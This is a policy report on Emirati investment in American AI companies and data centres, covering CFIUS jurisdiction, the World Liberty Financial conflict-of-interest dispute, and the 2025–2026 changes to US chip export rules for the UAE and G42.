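The stakes are probably too small to require a filing on the ground of state ownership, since that rule applies only to stakes with at least 25% of the votes. Anthropic's $65 billion round valued the company at $965 billion, so a quarter of it would have cost about $241 billion, nearly five times the size of MGX's first fund. Even at the February round's valuation of $380 billion, a quarter would have cost $95 billion. MGX had bought some shares earlier, presumably at lower prices, but no public information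 suggests that it holds close to 25%.

CFIUS could still review a much smaller stake if the developer is a TID US business and the stake gives MGX a qualifying right. A large AI company could qualify as a TID US business because of export-controlled technology or the personal data its users enter. A seat or an observer on OpenAI's board would be a qualifying right, and access to unpublished details of how a model was trained could also count. Access to ordinary financial reports would not, because the rules treat them separately from technical information.

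Little is public about the terms MGX negotiated. Varghese mentions no board seat, observer or technical access at any of the three developers. Co-leading a round usually means providing a large share of the money and helping to set the price. It often gives an investor the bargaining power to ask for further rights, but it is not itself a right that CFIUS recognises. Shares bought in a public offering normally carry a vote and few other rights.

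No CFIUS review of MGX's stakes in OpenAI, xAI or Anthropic is publicly known. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so some reviews may have taken place. The companies may also have given MGX purely passive shares so that CFIUS would have nothing to review, as Cerebras tried to do with G42.

CFIUS reviews foreign investments in existing American businesses, not the construction of new ones. Stargate's new data centres could therefore fall largely outside its jurisdiction, unless an American partner contributed an existing business to the venture or the land was near a sensitive site. The chips need no export licence because they stay in the United States. This means a foreign investor can help pay for some of the largest AI computing sites in the country without a routine review under either CFIUS or export control rules.

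MGX and its partners have acquired Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, and committed another $5 billion to expand it. CFIUS could review that purchase if MGX gained control or the relevant rights, but it might not be able to review the same investment in a new data centre on undeveloped land.

TikTok is a clearer case for CFIUS review than any of the AI developers. MGX took 15% of TikTok's US business in January 2026, and one of its executives joined the board. The business holds personal data on a very large number of Americans, so the stake has the features that CFIUS looks for, although it is too small to trigger the filing rule for state investors. A separate 2024 law governed the sale. It required ByteDance to give up control of the US business or face a ban, and left the government to decide whether the new ownership was acceptable.

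### A faster route for known investors

In his America First Investment Policy memorandum of 21 February 2025, President Trump promised a fast-track process for investors from partner countries who distanced themselves from US adversaries. He also wanted CFIUS to replace open-ended mitigation agreements with specific actions that a company could complete. He proposed wider CFIUS powers over newly built businesses, but these were aimed at foreign adversaries rather than Abu Dhabi.

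The Treasury announced the Known Investor pilot on 8 May 2025. Under the pilot, frequent investors give CFIUS information about their ownership and ties to other countries before they have a deal to file. The committee can then spend less time on the investor and more on the target. The pilot did not exempt anyone from review.

Faster review of familiar investors makes administrative sense. A fund such as MGX may buy into a dozen American companies in two years, and its answers about its owners and chairman will hardly change between filings. Cerebras announced clearance ten months after signing its agreement with G42, and unfilled posts caused part of that delay. Faster review would also free staff to examine Chinese buyers more closely.

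The objection to the pilot is that an investor's record can be a poor guide to the risk of its next purchase. A fund that was harmless as the owner of an office block might not be harmless with access to an AI laboratory's technical secrets. Emirati investors are also harder to assess than most British or Japanese ones, because their links to China can run through related companies. G42's Chinese fund moved to Lunate, which is tied to G42 through a chairman's interests, so a questionnaire about G42 alone would have missed it. CFIUS could address this in the pilot by asking about the whole group and checking the answers again later. The pilot would be a poor fit for Abu Dhabi if it mainly rewarded investors for past clearances.

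Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee object on more political grounds, pointing out that the UAE had reportedly lobbied for faster approvals and that the Treasury announced the pilot within about a week of a large Emirati deal involving the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

### World Liberty Financial and the conflict-of-interest dispute

Trump and his sons launched that company, World Liberty Financial, in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later the President's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of it, in a deal that stayed secret for a year. The Senate Banking Democrats, citing the Wall Street Journal, say Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and Witkoff family entities at least $31 million.

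G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

MGX's connection came through Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. MGX had agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, and World Liberty announced in May 2025 that MGX would pay with USD1, World Liberty's new stablecoin (a digital token meant to be worth one dollar). Binance received the tokens and could redeem them, so the $2 billion was not a gift to the Trump family. But World Liberty earns interest on the dollars backing the tokens until Binance redeems them. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year, of which the family would be entitled to about $30 million.

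The Senate Banking Democrats also cite the rise in USD1's market value from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion as evidence of enrichment. The rise overstates the benefit, because most of that value is money World Liberty owes to token holders.

#### The ten policy actions

The staff report lists ten actions that it says benefited the UAE after the January 2025 purchase:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
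| 31 March 2025 | CFIUS clears G42's investment in Cerebras |
| 8 May 2025 | Treasury announces the Known Investor pilot |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce rescinds the Biden administration's rule on AI chip exports |
| 13 May 2025 | State Department approves a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE |
| 14 May 2025 | The two governments announce a preliminary agreement on chips |
| 29 May 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission drops its lawsuit against Binance |
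| 22 October 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao |
| 19 November 2025 | Commerce authorises chip exports to G42 |
| 22 January 2026 | MGX acquires 15% of TikTok's US business |
| 23 February 2026 | G42 announces its part in a State Department programme on AI supply chains |

The items differ a good deal in strength. The pardon and the end of the Binance lawsuit directly helped a business partner of World Liberty. The chip authorisation named G42, whose executives sat on World Liberty's board. By contrast, the rescinded export rule had applied to most of the world, and many American technology companies wanted it gone. CFIUS had been reviewing the Cerebras deal since the Biden administration, and the companies had removed G42's voting rights before Trump won the election. The last item is a company's announcement about its own role in a US government programme.

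The dates also weaken one of the report's suggestions. Trump promised a fast track in February 2025, more than two months before World Liberty announced MGX's use of its stablecoin, so the announcement cannot have prompted the idea. But the promise came after Sheikh Tahnoon's January purchase, and the dates alone cannot rule out a connection between the two.

The White House denies any conflict of interest and says the President's assets are in a trust managed by his children. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about the Emirati investment and that his sons were handling the business. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the deal. These denials are about who ran the company, and a family trust does not stop the family from profiting from it.

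The Senate Banking Democrats write that the events "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, but they produce no message, witness or document that shows an official trading a decision for money. If the reports of the payments are accurate, they establish a conflict of interest, which exists when an official's family profits from a party that his decisions affect, whether or not the money changed any decision.

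In February 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to have CFIUS examine the 49% stake. CFIUS appears to have a stronger legal case for jurisdiction here than over MGX's shares in the AI developers. A 49% holding with two board seats could amount to control of an American business, in which case CFIUS would not need to show that the business held sensitive data or technology. It is less clear whether the parties had to file. The rule for state investors depends on how much of the buyer a foreign government owns, and Sheikh Tahnoon, though he is the UAE's national security adviser, may have bought the stake as a private investor. If CFIUS found a risk it could not resolve, the President, whose family sold the shares, would decide whether to block the deal.

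## How chip exports to G42 went from licences to a temporary exemption, 2025 to 2026

G42 depended on BIS for licences to bring chips to Abu Dhabi. Its prospects looked poor at the start of 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide framework for exports of AI chips and model weights. The rule capped chip sales to most countries, including the UAE, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*. Unlike the 2023 licence requirement, the cap would have limited the total number of chips the country could receive.

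The cap never applied. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Trump administration announced on 12 May that it would rescind the rule, as Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* recounts.

G42 still needed licences, however, because BIS went on enforcing the 2023 controls.

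### The May 2025 framework

President Trump toured the Gulf that week, and the American and Emirati governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. The best-known figures come from a Bloomberg report published during the negotiations. According to Invezz's *US considers deal to let UAE import over a million advanced Nvidia* (2025), the UAE would be able to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year through 2027. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42's share, up to 100,000 chips a year, was far more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed.

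Many of the chips would go to a new data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 leads the project, with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE*, the first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI will help operate and will use as the main tenant. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that in October 2026 G42 still expected to open the first 200 megawatts that year.

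The White House said the UAE had committed in return to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", according to The Cipher Brief. The UAE also promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the UAE had reaffirmed this promise. The announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), gave no amount, no deadline and no list of investments that would count, so outsiders cannot check whether the UAE has kept the promise.

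### G42's first licences

In October 2025 the administration granted the first approvals under the framework, clearing chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle and leaving out G42. In Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, a G42 spokesperson responded that the company had "gold-standard" measures against diversion and could safely own the chips itself. Ownership mattered to G42 because a company that only houses Oracle's servers cannot decide who uses them or train its own models on them.

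G42 got its authorisation on 19 November, for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors. That is about a third of the yearly number Bloomberg had reported, but the gap in computing power was smaller because Blackwell chips are more powerful than H100s. The 35,000 processors would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). At that ratio, the whole 5-gigawatt campus would need about 1.75 million chips.

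The Commerce Department reportedly approved the sale only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. It also imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 said it would run the chips under its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it described as approved under BIS guidelines.

Deliveries were slow. By early July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size, according to Just Security, which attributes much of the delay to disputes within the administration. War added to the problem after the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March.

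### The rule of 10 July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of export control country groups D:3 and D:4, which exist because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, and into A:5, which consists mostly of close American allies. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only member of A:5 that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the group.

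The move made it easier to send the UAE drones, satellites and some military equipment. It would also have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS does not enforce that requirement for A:5 countries. BIS therefore made an exception. Under the Federal Register notice, advanced computing items still need a licence for the UAE unless the recipient and every end user belong to one of these groups:

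- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

The companies are listed in the new Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the regulations. G42's entry is narrower than those of the American companies. It covers G42 Cloud Technology but not subsidiaries in general, so a G42 business such as Presight AI would apparently still need a licence.

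MGX is not on the list. BIS wrote only that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for chips and servers.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The rule does not require the Secretary to consult the Pentagon, where some officials were sceptical of G42.

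#### Three shipments, and one of them again in April

The table applies the July rule to servers with advanced AI chips that an American supplier wants to send to Abu Dhabi.

| Recipient | Date | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core42 | September 2026 | No | Core42 is on the list |
| MGX | September 2026 | Yes | MGX is not on the list, but BIS has promised a favourable review |
| An unlisted Emirati firm | September 2026 | Yes | The firm has neither an exemption nor a promise |
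| Core42 | 7 April 2027 | Yes, unless BIS has acted | The exemption expires on 6 April |

Core42's exemption depends on who the end user of the servers is. If Core42 received them for a state-owned oil company to operate, the company would be an end user and the supplier would need a licence. A customer who only rents computing time from Core42 does not receive the servers, so the exemption probably still applies. Separate rules on prohibited users and uses, such as the Entity List, apply even when the exemption does.

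MGX has to wait for a decision, and BIS can still refuse or attach conditions. But the exemption depends on the recipient and the end users, not on who pays. If MGX financed servers that Core42 received and ran, the export would probably not need a licence. The promise of a favourable review matters mainly if MGX wants to hold the hardware itself.

Little has changed for companies that are not on the list. They can apply for a licence, ask to join the list or rent computing power from a company already on it. Greenberg Traurig cautions that the practical benefits for some companies in the UAE may be smaller than the headlines suggest.

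The rule does not require Core42 to return servers it receives before 7 April 2027, so the company has a reason to buy as many as it can afford, house and power before then.

### What it means to "become U.S. companies"

BIS wrote in the notice accompanying the rule that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their exemption if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. It did not define "U.S. companies", which could refer to where a company is incorporated or headquartered, who owns most of its shares or who controls it.

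The phrase is also missing from the regulation, under which the exemption expires on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Read literally, the regulation would let the exemption lapse if BIS did nothing, even if G42 had become American by any definition, and would let BIS extend it even if G42 had not changed.

Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people. The Next Web's summary of the Bloomberg report also mentions the option of setting up a new company in the United States.

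If an American company bought most of G42 in Abu Dhabi, CFIUS would normally have nothing to review, as with Microsoft's investment in 2024. But a new American company with Emirati shareholders could be a US business, in which case CFIUS could review their stakes as foreign investments.

Suppose several American funds together owned 60% of the new company, and Sheikh Tahnoon's Royal Group owned 40% and had seats on the board. CFIUS might still decide that Royal Group controlled the company, because it can treat a dominant minority of the votes as control. CFIUS probably would not have jurisdiction over the founding of a company from scratch, but it could if the company took over an existing American business or if Royal Group bought its shares later.

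BIS could thus accept G42 as a US company while CFIUS regarded it as foreign-controlled. An American majority would help security most if the American owners chose the managers, saw the customer records and could refuse customers. If passive funds made up that majority, Sheikh Tahnoon would keep much the same control as before.

### The arguments over the exemption

The administration presents the rule largely as a reward for an ally. BIS cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help in the war against Iran and its work on export controls. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* adds that the two countries' militaries set up a joint AI task force in Abu Dhabi in July 2026. These are good reasons to sell the UAE drones but weaker reasons to exempt G42 from chip licences, because a country can be a reliable partner against Iran and still have companies that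 do business with China.

The commercial case for the exports is more relevant. The US government wants the Gulf to build its AI industry on American technology instead of Huawei's, and G42 has removed its Huawei equipment. American companies will operate much of the new computing capacity themselves, in guarded buildings. In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called the UAE and G42 critical partners in the AI race, according to G42 (2026). These arguments are strongest for sites that Microsoft or OpenAI runs, and weaker for the chips that G42's exemption covers, which G42 owns and operates itself.

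Senator Elizabeth Warren called the rule a "corrupt deal" because of Sheikh Tahnoon's reported stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she also cited the risk that the chips would be diverted to China and demanded testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) points out that the rule contains no evidence that the family's business influenced it.

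Just Security argues that chips exported without a licence are not subject to the limits on remote access by Chinese users, because those limits were licence conditions. The US government would also have less information about how G42 protects the weights of American models on its machines. In exchange for the exemption, Just Security argues, the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China.

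The objection about remote access is hard to answer, because without licence conditions Washington relies more heavily on G42's own checks. G42 may well keep Chinese customers out, since it has a lot to lose. Just Security's broader claim that the administration has given away its control over computing power is overstated, because the exemption lasts only nine months and G42 will need newer chips after April 2027, which gives Washington a chance to ask for something in return.

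That leverage is useful only if officials are willing to withhold the exemption. Licences for G42 had been contentious within the administration, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system leaves no room for that debate. The debate could reopen when the exemption expires, but by then G42 may have bought most of the chips it can use.

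### November 2026 and the new Congress

On 15 November 2026 the UAE, the United States and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a statement on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. The signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They also called for stronger enforcement of national rules against unwanted access to those technologies. The declaration gives the US government a basis for asking what the UAE does about Chinese customers, but it does not replace the conditions that G42's licences contained.

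A new American rule four days later addressed remote access more directly. Exporters have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This narrows the gap that Just Security identified in July. If the requirement applies to recipients on the July list, Core42 could not rely on its exemption to buy chips for a large Chinese customer. Smaller rentals could still fall below the threshold, and a Chinese company that rents through an intermediary may be hard to identify.

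In early December, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Warren has co-sponsored a bill that would require security mechanisms for advanced chips. These mechanisms could help the government find diverted hardware, but would not by themselves identify a customer using the chips remotely.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, is in line to chair it and could then call the hearings she has been demanding. A law to end G42's exemption would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, but committees can demand documents and testimony without his consent. They will have three months to do so before the exemption expires.
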